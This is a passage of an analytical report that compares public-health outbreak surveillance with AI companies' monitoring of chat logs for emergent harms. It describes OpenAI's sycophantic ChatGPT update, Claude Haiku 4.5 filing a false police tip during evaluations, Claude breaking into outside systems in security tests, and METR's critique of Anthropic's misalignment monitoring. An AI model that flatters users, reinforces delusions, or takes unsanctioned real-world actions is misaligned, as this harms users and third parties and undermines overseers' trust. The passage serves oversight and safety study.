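One investigation shows how long this could take. On 16 and 17 February 2004, participating hospitals recorded 1,803 patients with vomiting and 942 with diarrhoea, compared with expected counts of 1,487 and 729. The department sent specimen kits for 20 children to five outpatient clinics. Specimens came back from only ten children, and many were unusable. A state laboratory tested five for viruses and found norovirus in four. The results reached the department on 24 March. Balter and colleagues put the delay at six weeks, though the dates they give are 37 days apart. Meanwhile, outbreaks in schools and restaurants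 had also pointed to norovirus.

### What 236 signals led to

Balter and colleagues audited all 236 signals for vomiting or diarrhoea between 15 November 2001 and 15 August 2004. Of these, 98 were citywide and 138 were local. Seventy-three of the citywide signals occurred during the yearly epidemics of norovirus and rotavirus. A rise in diarrhoea after a massive power cut in August 2003 was probably real too, although nobody found the cause. Staff could not connect any other citywide signal, or any local one, to an outbreak.

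Over the same period, the department investigated 49 outbreaks of stomach illness that it had learned about in other ways. The surveillance system had detected none of them.

| Why the system produced no signal | Outbreaks |
|---|---|
| Few or no patients went to an emergency department | 36 |
| Many patients were visitors who fell ill after leaving the city | 2 |
| Patients went to hospitals outside the system | 3 |
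| Patients arrived over several days or weeks | 3 |
| Hospitals recorded a group code, such as "school incident", instead of symptoms | 2 |
| A combination of these problems | 2 |
| No reason given | 1 |

Better statistics would have helped detect few of these outbreaks. In 38 of the 49, many or all of the patients never went to an emergency department in the city, so the emergency department records contained little evidence of the outbreak. A finer analysis might have caught one or two of the others, as the later study of the school outbreak suggests, but it would have produced many more signals to check.

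The missed outbreaks are strong evidence against relying on the system for local events, because other investigations had already confirmed them. The evidence about the local signals is weaker, because staff documented only 20 of the 236 follow-ups in writing and rarely had specimens to test. Some of the signals they could not confirm may have been small outbreaks.

Staff often waited a day to see whether a signal continued, which took little work. In the system's first year, according to Heffernan and colleagues, none of the 43 local signals for fever or respiratory illness lasted more than a day in the same area, so waiting would have ruled out all of them. But each day of waiting shortens the early warning that the system is meant to provide.

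The system was much better at detecting large epidemics. On 25 December 2001 it produced a citywide signal for respiratory illness, the first sign of that winter's influenza. Laboratories noticed more positive tests two weeks later, and a network of reporting doctors saw more flu-like illness a week after that. The department used such signals to tell doctors what was arriving, but the laboratories still had to confirm that it was influenza.

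The system could also reassure officials. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, and during the Republican National Convention in 2004, it showed that there was no citywide excess of acutely ill patients. This reassurance applies only to events large enough to change the citywide count. Tamkin and colleagues similarly warn that Clio cannot prove that a harmful pattern is absent.

### Triage, verification and risk assessment

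The World Health Organization (WHO) developed separate names for the stages of confirmation, for use in emergencies where laboratories may be far away. In *Evaluation of a multi-component early warning system for pastoralist populations*, Baertlein, Dubad and colleagues (2024) applied these names to a system run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in an area of Ethiopia where many people are semi-nomadic herders.

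In WHO's terms, a signal is unverified information about a possible acute risk to health. It becomes an event once someone verifies it. An event becomes an alert if a risk assessment finds that it needs a response.

Most of MSF's signals came by phone from volunteers in the community. Supervisors first triaged the reports, discarding any that plainly weren't health events or didn't meet set criteria. An epidemiologist compared the rest with case definitions and phoned for more details where necessary. If a report passed these checks, a team went to the community, spoke to elders and visited five to ten households around the suspected cases. MSF then decided on a response using a plan that already specified which diseases it could respond to, at what threshold and how.

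| Stage, February 2019 to January 2021 | Number | Share of all signals |
|---|---|---|
| Signals received | 1,010 | 100% |
| Passed the first screening | 265 | 26% |
| Verified as events | 168 | 17% |
| Assessed for risk | 119 | 12% |
| Alerts | 58 | 6% |
| Responses | 29 | 3% |

The PPV of a signal therefore depends on what counts as real. It was 17% for events and 6% for alerts. (The study's text gives 14% for events, which matches the reports from community volunteers alone.)

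Of the reports from other organisations, 60% proved to be events, a much higher share than for reports from volunteers, because somebody had usually checked them already. But the volunteers supplied 46 of the 58 alerts, so MSF would have lost most of its alerts if it had ignored volunteers because most of their reports were false alarms. User complaints might likewise supply most of an AI company's warnings of new harms, even though most complaints would probably be false alarms.

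The steps that took less effort were also faster. MSF took a day or less to verify 81% of the signals it followed up, but completed only 40% of risk assessments within two days. The median time from a volunteer's report to a response was nine days.

The word "verified" can be misleading. Dureab, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of electronic disease early warning system for improved disease surveillance*, found that Yemen's system sent 2,075 automatic text-message alarms in 2013. Staff verified 75% of them as true, but only six outbreaks were confirmed that year. Several alarms may have concerned the same outbreak, and in many cases "true" probably meant only that enough patients fitted the case definition to pass the threshold.

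Verification was also slow. In 2016, during a war, staff checked only 21% of 3,721 urgent alarms within 24 hours. That year, health facilities in Al Bayda governorate reported many cases of acute watery diarrhoea several weeks before the authorities declared a cholera outbreak in the capital. Nobody verified those reports in time because the country lacked the means to follow them up.

### From a cluster to a banned account

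At Anthropic, confirmation starts when a staff member finds a suspicious cluster in the results of a Clio safety run. Authorised staff then read the flagged conversations. Tamkin and colleagues report three cases in which this led Anthropic to remove accounts.

In the search-engine spam case, each conversation was acceptable on its own, so investigators had to examine the accounts together.

In another case, many accounts used the same complicated prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. Each conversation broke a rule, but Anthropic generally doesn't remove an account for a single violation of this kind. It removed these accounts because they were coordinated. The third case began with heavy traffic from several accounts, whose owners turned out to be reselling access to Claude.

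Before the 2024 US elections, Claude picked out conversations about US politics, voting and democratic participation, and Clio clustered them. Most of the clusters that Tamkin and colleagues mention were harmless, such as explanations of the political system. When a cluster worried staff, they often ran Clio again, then read a limited number of conversations and removed accounts if the evidence justified it. Most of the removed accounts had been used for ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which Anthropic's rules forbid.

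The second Clio run, like New York's request for midday logs, gathers more data before anyone reads individual records. Staff then read individual records, because a cluster can contain innocent people. Suppose 200 accounts ask for keywords about garden furniture, and 170 belong to a spammer. The other 30 may belong to people who sell garden furniture, and automatically banning the whole cluster would ban them too. Anthropic therefore takes no automatic action based on clusters alone.

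Tamkin and colleagues do not report how many suspicious clusters turned out to be harmless, so nobody outside the company can calculate a PPV like the one for Ethiopia.

All these cases were also easier to confirm than an emergent harm would be. Anthropic's rules served as a case definition, and the company's records showed whether an account had broken them. If users were becoming isolated because they talked to Claude instead of their friends, no rule would settle whether that was a harm. Most of the evidence would be in their lives outside the chat, and Clio analyses only conversations.

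### OpenAI's sycophantic update, April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. A week later it published an explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The episode is a useful test of how signals are confirmed because OpenAI had some evidence of the problem before the release.

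That evidence conflicted. OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behaviour looked good. Users also seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gives it to a small group and compares them with everyone else. But some of the experienced staff who try out each model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy. The company chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and released the update.

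The numbers were less independent of the update's training than they looked. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favour agreeable answers, and it judged the A/B test partly by the same kind of rating. Because the model had been trained to win approval, winning it in the test could not show whether its answers were good for users. The testers' impressions came from a different source, much like a call from a doctor who has noticed something odd on the ward, which is how New York's health department learned of the outbreak at the school.

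The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early use and internal signals, including user feedback, for two days, and by Sunday it was clear to the company that something was wrong. OpenAI gives no figures for this feedback. Late on Sunday night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

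The whole episode therefore lasted about five days, far less than New York's 37 days for a few norovirus results. But exposure was wide, since 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI withdrew the update before it understood the fault in detail. Knowing that the behaviour had come with the update was enough to justify restoring the old version. Even on 2 May, it offered only an "early assessment" of how several training changes might have combined to cause the problem. A health department can likewise close a restaurant before finding out which dish was contaminated.

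*GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* points to press reports of people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced, and says this had been happening for some time before the April update. Restoring the earlier version ended the sudden worsening, but a company that used that version as its baseline would have treated the older harm as normal.

OpenAI has since promised to block a release based on testers' impressions even if the measurements look good. This will probably delay some harmless updates, since testers can be wrong too, but a delay does much less damage than releasing a harmful update to hundreds of millions of people.

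### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police collect information from the public. Claude filled in the site's form, indicating that it might know something about a case.

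Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, 81 days after it was sent, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police had not known about it until then. They searched the website's records and found the tip, which had been marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators.

Two days later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described this kind of behaviour alongside other unintended actions and reported that the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact. In Philadelphia, that was partly because of a spam filter. A more convincing tip might have sent detectives after an innocent person, and they could have done a lot of harm in 81 days.

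No method based on counts would have found this case, because a single false tip causes no rise and forms no cluster. Confirming it was easy once Anthropic and the police spoke, because Anthropic had the record of what Claude did and the police had the record of what they received. Nearly all of the delay came before they spoke.

A confirmed case is also a reason to search for others, and the first search may miss some. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that after Anthropic discovered Claude had broken into outside computer systems during security tests, the company's first scan missed one incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

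### What could serve as the laboratory test

A laboratory test for norovirus is useful because it does not depend on the data that produced the signal. Conversation logs have no equivalent test, partly because confirming a harm from a chatbot means showing both that the chatbot behaved badly and that somebody was worse off as a result.

Staff can try to reproduce the chatbot's behaviour by writing conversations similar to those in the suspicious cluster and running them on the old and new versions. They would run each conversation many times because a chatbot's replies vary. Suppose the new version gives dangerous advice in 2% of replies and the old one in 0.1%. In 300 runs of each, staff should expect about six dangerous replies from the new version and probably none from the old. The test could take hours instead of weeks, and it would also show whether the update was responsible.

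Failing to reproduce the behaviour is weaker evidence than reproducing it. OpenAI found that in some cases ChatGPT's memory of a user's earlier conversations made sycophancy worse. A test on a new account might therefore miss the problem even if people who had used ChatGPT for months were getting sycophantic replies.

To learn whether anyone was harmed, the company could ask users, as New York phoned patients and MSF visited households. It might ask a random sample of people on each version of the chatbot whether they followed its advice and what happened. But people who believe a delusion will not report it as a harm, and many of those who suffered most may not answer. Contacting only the users in a suspicious cluster would be riskier, because a message about a private conversation could frighten someone already in distress.

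Researchers can also run a case-control study, as New York did after the power cut. They compare people who became ill with similar people who did not, and look for differences in what they ate or did beforehand. An AI company could compare users who complained of harm with similar users who had not, and check how often the suspect advice appeared in each group's conversations. If it appeared for 30 of 100 users who complained and 5 of 100 who had not, the link would deserve serious attention. It would not prove that the advice caused the harm, because people who remember bad advice may be more likely to complain.

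Medical records come closest to an independent test. Reiter's *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs* describes a study by Olsen and colleagues (2026) of psychiatric notes covering 1.5 million people in Denmark. In notes from September 2022 to June 2025, they found 38 cases in which a chatbot had caused harm, for example by strengthening a delusion or mania. A clinician had met each of these patients, so the evidence doesn't depend on a model's reading of a chat. But a case appears in the notes only if the patient mentions the chatbot and the clinician writes it down. Collecting records over almost three years is also too slow to confirm a signal from last week.

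Clinical trials can establish harm more rigorously, but they are too small to find rare harms. Reiter describes one in which 100 patients used a Google system before a medical appointment while doctors watched. The doctors never had to stop a session, but they stepped in three times with safety information or minor corrections. With only 100 sessions and none stopped, the true rate of sessions that need stopping could still be as high as 3%.

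Reports from outsiders are the least systematic evidence, but they can reveal effects that the logs don't contain. A relative may notice that someone has stopped sleeping, and a police force can check whether it received a tip. Reiter notes that most people have never heard of the websites that collect such reports, and that the company usually keeps what users tell it as commercially sensitive data. A newspaper article about people who had spiralled after asking a chatbot questions prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), which examined the harms from OpenAI's sycophantic update.

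A company would need at least two of these sources. Reproducing the behaviour could confirm within a day that a new version gives dangerous advice. Complaints, surveys or medical records could later show how many people the advice hurt.

### When to act before confirmation

Waiting for confirmation can cause harm if the signal is real, while acting at once can cause harm if it is false. Let p be the probability that the signal is real. Let H be the harm that acting now would prevent while staff investigate, and C the cost of acting needlessly, measured on the same scale. Acting now is better on average if

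p × H > (1 − p) × C

or, rearranged, if p is greater than C ÷ (H + C). If a needless response would cost a tenth as much as the harm it might prevent, p has to exceed about 9%. If the two are equal, p has to exceed 50%.

In the Ethiopian data, a new signal had only a 6% chance of becoming an alert, too low to justify even the cheaper of these two responses. Once MSF had verified the signal as an event, the chance rose to 35%, which would justify the cheaper response but not the more expensive one. Verification usually took less than a day, so it made sense to wait for it even when waiting for a laboratory result would not have.

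Nobody can measure H and C precisely for most harms, but it is often obvious which is larger. On 17 August 2003, soon after the power cut, New York sent doctors an alert without knowing what was causing the diarrhoea. It asked them to remind patients to throw away perishable food bought before the power failed, and it gave the press the same message. If the signal had been false, people would have lost some food that was probably spoiled anyway. MSF's teams also handed out soap and chlorine on their first visit to affected households, before they had finished assessing the risk. However, Balter and colleagues say that a health department needs a diagnosis before it starts a vaccination or antibiotic programme.

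The responses open to an AI company differ in the same way.

| Response | Cost if the signal is false | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Save the relevant logs and watch more closely | Staff time and some loss of privacy | Mostly |
| Add a caution to the system prompt | Some needless warnings | Yes, within hours |
| Restore the previous version | Users lose improvements for a few days | Yes |
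| Tell an outside organisation that may be affected | A wasted check and some embarrassment | Not entirely |
| Remove accounts | Innocent users lose access and perhaps their work | Only if someone notices the mistake |
| Report a user to the police | An investigation of an innocent person | No |

Account bans are harder to undo than they look. A user can appeal, but at Anthropic only about 3.5 of every 100 banned accounts led to an appeal in the first half of 2026. A mistaken ban may well stand because the user doesn't appeal. Anthropic is therefore right to require stronger evidence for a ban than OpenAI needed to restore an old model.

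Anthropic has also acted before confirmation when the possible harm was very large. When it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied its stricter protections, known as ASL-3, as a precaution, before it had determined whether the model was capable enough to require them. The protections made the model harder to steal and limited its use for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. thezvi's *Claude 4 You* argues that a developer that might soon need such protections needs them now. They probably affected ordinary users little, because Anthropic expected them to cause refusals only on a very narrow set of topics.

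Even easy responses can cause problems if a company makes them too often. New York had about 86 signals for stomach illness a year. If it had sent doctors an alert for each one, they would have received more than one a week and probably stopped reading them. Similarly, if a company added a caution to the system prompt after every suspicious cluster, the chatbot would become tiresome and users might learn to ignore its warnings.

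Acting early can also limit the evidence, because the new version stops producing conversations to study once a company restores the old one. New York's investigators had a similar problem when patients went home before anyone could collect specimens. The company should keep a copy of the withdrawn version so that staff can still test it. The withdrawal also provides some evidence. If complaints fall within days, the update was probably responsible, just as a doctor suspects a drug if a rash fades when the patient stops taking it.

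## Which practices would transfer, and where the comparison fails

The case for borrowing from public health is an argument from analogy. Syndromic surveillance detects some outbreaks early and AI companies hold similar data, so similar methods should detect some harms early. That follows only if the conditions that make the methods work in hospitals also hold for chat logs:

- The records contain indirect traces of what staff are looking for.
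- Enough of the people affected leave such a trace.
- The background is stable enough to predict.
- Staff can check a signal against other evidence.
- Someone can act on a confirmed signal, and will.

### Testing the conditions on chat logs

Chat logs do contain indirect traces of harm, but these are often possible causes rather than consequences. A log might show a chatbot telling a tenant not to see a lawyer but not whether the tenant lost the flat, so the company has to find out whether any harm followed. Epidemiologists start with a consequence in an emergency record, such as vomiting, and have to work back to the cause, such as what the patient ate.

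Whether enough people leave a trace depends on the harm. Colón-González and colleagues estimated how many influenza cases in England never reach the surveillance data. Of 1,000 people with symptoms, about 100 see a family doctor in working hours, 64 of those go to a practice that sends data, and doctors record only about four of them as having a flu-like illness.

Cases of harm from a chatbot would be missed in a similar way. Suppose a chatbot's advice hurts 1,000 users a day and the fault is visible in 500 of their conversations. If the company samples 1% of conversations and its classifier detects 80% of the visible faults in that sample, it also finds four. But the company could run the classifier on every conversation and find 400, whereas England's health service cannot make sick people visit a doctor.

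The background in chat logs is much less stable than in a hospital. Visits for vomiting vary by weekday and season, which a regression can account for. Chat logs can also change with each model release. If a company releases a new model every two months, an eight-week baseline will include a release on about nine days out of ten. The problem is worst for open clusters, whose membership also changes between runs. It largely disappears if the company compares users of the new model with users of the old one on the same day, because that comparison needs no history.

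When staff check a signal, they can often reproduce the chatbot's behaviour within hours, but they can seldom show that it injured someone.

An AI company has more power to act than a health department, but it may be less willing to. OpenAI replaced a sycophantic version of ChatGPT with an earlier one in about a day, whereas a health department cannot withdraw norovirus. Users seemed to like the sycophantic version in early tests, and a company that withdraws a popular but harmful behaviour may lose some users to a competitor. A health department does not face this risk when it warns people about a restaurant.

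### Users who adapt and instruments that change

Germs evolve, but fraudsters can also read papers about surveillance and respond by rewording their requests or spreading them over more accounts. Anthropic considered whether an outsider could distort a study of its logs by planting conversations, and judged this impractical. The outsider would not know the dates of the sample, and the planted conversations would have to survive random sampling, form a cluster above the minimum size and pass human review. These same obstacles make it easier for an abuser to stay out of the results.

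Some harm does not appear in chat logs. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) note that companies may be unable to detect incidents with diffuse effects and must rely on reports from the people affected. They cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A monitor should detect incidents in a running service more easily than a slow change in someone's beliefs.

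People also use several AI products. A scammer might plan a fraud with one chatbot, write the messages with another and make the pictures with a third, so each company sees only a part that looks harmless. Nobody combines the logs of AI companies the way New York's health department combines the files of dozens of hospitals.

The most awkward difference is that a company may use its own models both to answer users and to classify the logs. Suppose 9% of replies are sycophantic and the classifier detects 80% of them, so the company measures 7.2%. The company then upgrades both the chatbot and the classifier to a new model. If 12% of replies are now sycophantic and the classifier detects 60% of them, the company still measures 7.2%. It could avoid this by continuing to run the old classifier for several weeks after each release.

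### Advantages that epidemiologists lack

A company can have nearly complete records of its chats, except for those of customers whose contracts forbid storage. In one English area, only 7% of out-of-hours doctors' services sent data. Colón-González and colleagues estimated that this source would detect 5% of small outbreaks from contaminated tap water, and 93% if every service sent data. Full coverage would not improve detection from emergency department data, because few of these patients visit emergency departments.

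A company can also reread old conversations with a new question in mind. An epidemiologist who begins to suspect a brand of cheese in March cannot learn who ate it from the chief complaints recorded in January. Anthropic, by contrast, was able to search 481 million existing transcripts for further security incidents. A program first flagged 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then read those transcripts and found no further incidents as serious as those already known.

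The first step worked with little computation because internet access leaves an obvious mark in the text. Bad advice to a tenant doesn't, so a model would have to read far more of the transcripts to find it. And nobody can reread the conversations once a company has deleted them, as it may have promised users it would.

AI companies know when they released each update, so they can run fewer tests and risk fewer false alarms. Investigators of an outbreak usually have to work out when the contamination began. If they test 60 possible starting dates at a significance level of 0.01 and the tests are independent, they have a 45% chance of at least one false alarm. A company that tests only the date of its latest update has a 1% chance.

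When a faulty update reaches everyone at once, cases of harm also rise suddenly, and simple methods such as C1 detect a sudden rise much better than a gradual one. But everyone is exposed to the fault. Releasing an update to 1% of users first would expose fewer people and leave the other 99% as a comparison group, though a rare harm might then produce too few cases to notice.

### Case definitions beside open clusters

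The written case definition is the easiest practice to transfer. Anthropic already recommends fixed categories for counting. A health department would also record the definition's wording, its version, and examples of what counts and what does not.

Mengesha and colleagues offer a template for such definitions: "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" S is the subject, O the opportunity for harm, R the risk event and T the period. For the invented chatbot that discourages people from seeking help, the question could be "Among conversations that concern a legal problem, how many per week include advice from the assistant against seeing a lawyer?"

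Staff using the template must choose a denominator before they see the count. Mengesha and colleagues also suggest counting partial matches. If few conversations fit the whole definition but many fit most of it, the definition is probably too narrow. In this example, partial matches might include conversations in which the chatbot advised against seeing a doctor.

The main burden is the time it takes to write and test the definitions. Even if each of 20 definitions needed a separate daily run on 100,000 conversations, the runs would cost under $1,000 a day at the price Anthropic reported for Clio in 2024. The company would still need the clusters because they can suggest new definitions.

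### A budget for false alarms

In England, only about 0.8% of statistical alarms lead to public health action, according to Colón-González and colleagues. The system is still usable because staff can dismiss most alarms quickly with a standard risk-assessment tool.

Sidhu and colleagues warn that large numbers of alerts burden the people who must check them, and they recommend regularly reviewing the balance between false alarms and missed cases. AI companies have the same problem, and none seems to have published how many false alarms it accepts from clusters.

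A company could set its budget for checking alarms in staff hours, because some alarms take longer to check than others. If staff read 50 conversations for each alarm, at two minutes each, five alarms a day would take just over eight hours, or about one person's full working day. If the company acted on the same share of alarms as England does, that person would find something worth acting on about once every 25 days.

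That might be worth a salary, but the work would be dull, and a bored reviewer may dismiss the one alarm that matters. The company could reduce this risk by using part of the budget to follow up leads from people, such as the testers who had doubts about OpenAI's sycophantic update.

The company also cannot know how many real cases its budget causes it to miss unless it tests the system with harms whose size and starting date it already knows.

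### Planting simulated outbreaks

If a company finds no new harms in a year, either there were none or its methods missed them. Planted outbreaks can show which harms the methods would probably have caught.

Colón-González and colleagues modelled how many people fall ill each day and how many of them appear in the data, then added these cases to the expected background and ran the usual detection method. They repeated this for outbreaks of different sizes, with start dates on every second day of the year. Using family doctors' data, they found that the most contagious influenza strain took about 40 days to detect if it arrived in July and 47 if it arrived in November.

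The English method adds numbers to counts, so it takes the recording of symptoms for granted. A company could add whole conversations instead, which would also test whether the model summarises them properly and whether the clustering keeps them together. For the invented legal-advice harm, the company would:

1. Ask people outside the monitoring team to write several hundred conversations in which the chatbot discourages someone from seeking help, and tag them so that a program can remove them later.
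2. Add them to a copy of the logs at a chosen rate, such as 20 a day, on a date the monitoring team does not know.
3. Run the usual sampling, summaries, clustering and alarm rules, and let staff review the results as usual.
4. Record whether anyone noticed, how long it took and at which step the cases disappeared.
5. Repeat the test with other rates, dates and harms.

Step 4 shows the company what to fix. If the bad advice appears in the summaries but not in the clusters, a better summarising model would not help.

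Forty tests would give a rough estimate of the detection rate. If staff noticed 20, the true rate would probably be between 35% and 65%. At the 2024 price, 40 runs on 100,000 conversations each would cost about $2,000. Staff time would cost more, since reviewers would spend hours investigating planted cases. The company would also have to make sure that a planted case never led to a real warning or ban, and that staff didn't dismiss a real harm as another test.

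The results would probably be too optimistic, because conversations written for a test are often tidier and more alike than real ones, so they cluster more easily. Faulty replies from a withdrawn model, such as OpenAI's sycophantic one, would be more realistic. To widen the range, the company should invite doctors, lawyers, teachers and fraud investigators to suggest harms without telling the monitoring team.

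Anthropic's test of Clio on artificial conversations measured how well it described common subjects, not how well it found new harms. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* has a section on the company's tests of its monitoring of its own staff's use of Claude. The most useful addition from public health would be to plant examples of new kinds of harm in customers' logs, because this would measure how often clustering finds them instead of leaving it to guesswork.

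### A record of every signal

A company also needs to know what became of its real signals. New York could audit its stomach-illness signals because the department kept a list of them, but staff had written up few of the follow-ups. An AI company could avoid this weakness with a short form for each signal, recording the date, the count and its baseline, the version of the definition, what staff checked, what they concluded and why they closed the case.

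Sidhu and colleagues propose rules for incident reports that would suit this form. Each case gets a number that links the first report to later ones, and the writer marks each entry as known, estimated or unknown. Staff can therefore start a report on the first day without pretending to know the cause.

The record should include near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police was one. Aviation and other high-risk fields routinely collect near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely used equivalent for AI.

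Filling in the form might take ten minutes, but the bigger drawback is the legal risk. A written record that staff noticed a problem in March and closed the case could help someone sue the company in June, so lawyers may advise staff to write less. A law could protect honest records, just as some reporting systems protect people who report.

### A second source of data

The English study compared four sources, and the best one depended on the disease and the area. Companies have several possible second sources, including complaints to customer support, reports from doctors and teachers, and public incident databases.

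Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published safety frameworks of 11 AI developers. Six clearly described a channel for reporting problems, and about half described a dedicated process for investigating incidents. The frameworks don't show everything a company does, so the real numbers may be higher.

If Claude reads both the conversations and the complaints, it may overlook the same problem in both, so people should read a random sample of the complaints. Linking a complaint to a conversation requires the user's permission or a strong safety reason.

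This practice transfers well in principle but takes the most work. Hospitals already record patients' illnesses in a fairly standard form, but nobody routinely records that a chatbot contributed to a divorce or a bad investment. A company could start by asking everyone who contacts support whether the chatbot's advice led to any loss or injury, and counting the answers each week.

### Publishing what the system missed

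Health departments publish their failures surprisingly often, as New York did in its audit of stomach-illness signals. Other departments can then avoid relying on the same data for the same purpose.

Anthropic has also published individual failures, such as the gap in its biology classifiers. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published what share of harms its clustering missed, whether those harms were planted as tests or confirmed later.

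Companies have good reason to keep some details secret, because abusers could use a list of blind spots. But a company could publish detection rates for broad classes of harm, such as bad medical advice, without revealing its thresholds or the number of clusters. Anthropic used a similar rule in its 2026 pilot with outside researchers, when it shared most of the clusters about misuse but withheld those that described how users got around its safeguards.

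### What health departments could borrow in return

Health researchers could start by sharing more of their code and data. Gomes Ferreira and colleagues found that only three of the 15 studies they reviewed had public code and none had public data. The studies also lacked a common benchmark, so nobody can easily tell which system is best.

Health departments could adopt the facet. Instead of searching for letter strings, they could have a model answer a plain question about every triage note, the longer description a nurse writes when a patient arrives. During the 2019 vaping outbreak, they could have asked whether each note mentioned e-cigarettes, and asked the same about the previous year's notes to see when the injuries began. A model could also read notes in several languages, which would help in a field where most studies use English text.

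The method works less well on short records. A model summarising the complaint "SOB" (shortness of breath) has almost no information to use and may invent details. Sending patients' notes to an AI company would also create a privacy problem, so a department should run the model on its own computers.

Departments could copy two of Anthropic's arrangements for its pilot by testing questions on public data first and publishing the results exactly as the researchers received them. A public set of realistic but artificial complaints, with outbreaks hidden in it, would give health researchers the benchmark they lack.

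### The 2026 pilot with outside researchers

A health department is a public body separate from the hospitals it monitors. It can investigate a hospital that does not want to be investigated, and it does not compete with hospitals to sell medical care. The same AI company usually builds the product, measures the harm, decides whether to act and chooses what to publish.

Anthropic's pilot was an attempt to let outsiders do part of this work. In February 2026 the company began working with METR and with one group each at Stanford University and the University of Oxford. Each group wrote its own questions, and Anthropic ran them on about 250,000 conversations per group, all from April and May.

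The contracts limited Anthropic's review to the accuracy of the research, users' privacy, its own confidential information and information that could help people break its rules. The researchers could publish unwelcome findings. Anthropic removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study, not counting the Oxford facet it withdrew.

In more than half of the conversations the Stanford group studied, people gave Claude tasks that affect others or are hard to undo, which suggests that bad advice could do real damage. Oxford and METR also studied questions that matter to the public. Oxford looked at how users' feelings relate to Claude's behaviour, and METR looked at how much time Claude saves programmers.

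The pilot shows that outsiders can study a company's logs without reading private conversations, but it was not an independent search for harm. Anthropic chose groups it already knew and trusted, drew the samples, ran the tool and had the final say on what data to share. None of the groups set out to find emergent harms.

Anthropic says the work was also resource-intensive and slow by its own standards, partly because each data set needed legal and privacy reviews. The clusters appeared in August, six months after the partnerships began. That delay would be acceptable for research on long-term trends, but a warning system has to work within days.

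### METR's criticism of Anthropic's monitoring

On 20 October 2026 METR published a more critical assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. In it, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models with aims their developer did not intend, was low. They agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.

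The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The section they reviewed covers monitoring of Anthropic's own use of its models, so the criticism applies only indirectly to customers' chats. But it shows that a company's public report can give readers too favourable a picture.

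Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed only Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could not test the monitoring themselves. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

Anthropic has since given METR better access. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk-assessment team, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Under the new terms, Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis.

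An AI company can let outside reviewers publish their conclusions and still withhold the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's.

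In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small and too closely connected to Anthropic to be a check on it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority whenever it likes.

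The point about revocation would hold even if METR's staff were impartial. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. A voluntary check can still be useful. While collecting material to share with METR, Anthropic found the transcripts that its first scan had missed, before METR had read any of the material.

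### What companies must report

The law requires much less than either the pilot or METR's reviews. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU AI Office. These are incidents that lead to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights. For systems it classes as high-risk, the Act sets reporting deadlines of two days for a disruption of infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents.

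California's law, SB 53, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term covers catastrophic harm, injuries or deaths caused by stolen models or loss of control, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. Sidhu and colleagues point out that developers may have to report such deception before anyone has been hurt.

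The hypothetical chatbot that tells people not to see a lawyer would fall outside California's definition. In the EU, its developer would have to report it only if the advice led to one of the listed harms and someone linked the harm to the advice. Neither law requires a company to report an unconfirmed signal. Mengesha and colleagues add that neither law requires the authorities to publish the reports they receive.

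The EU also requires companies to monitor their models after release, but does not specify how they should analyse the data. Regulators could fill this gap by asking companies for the results of planted tests.

### The case for an outside body

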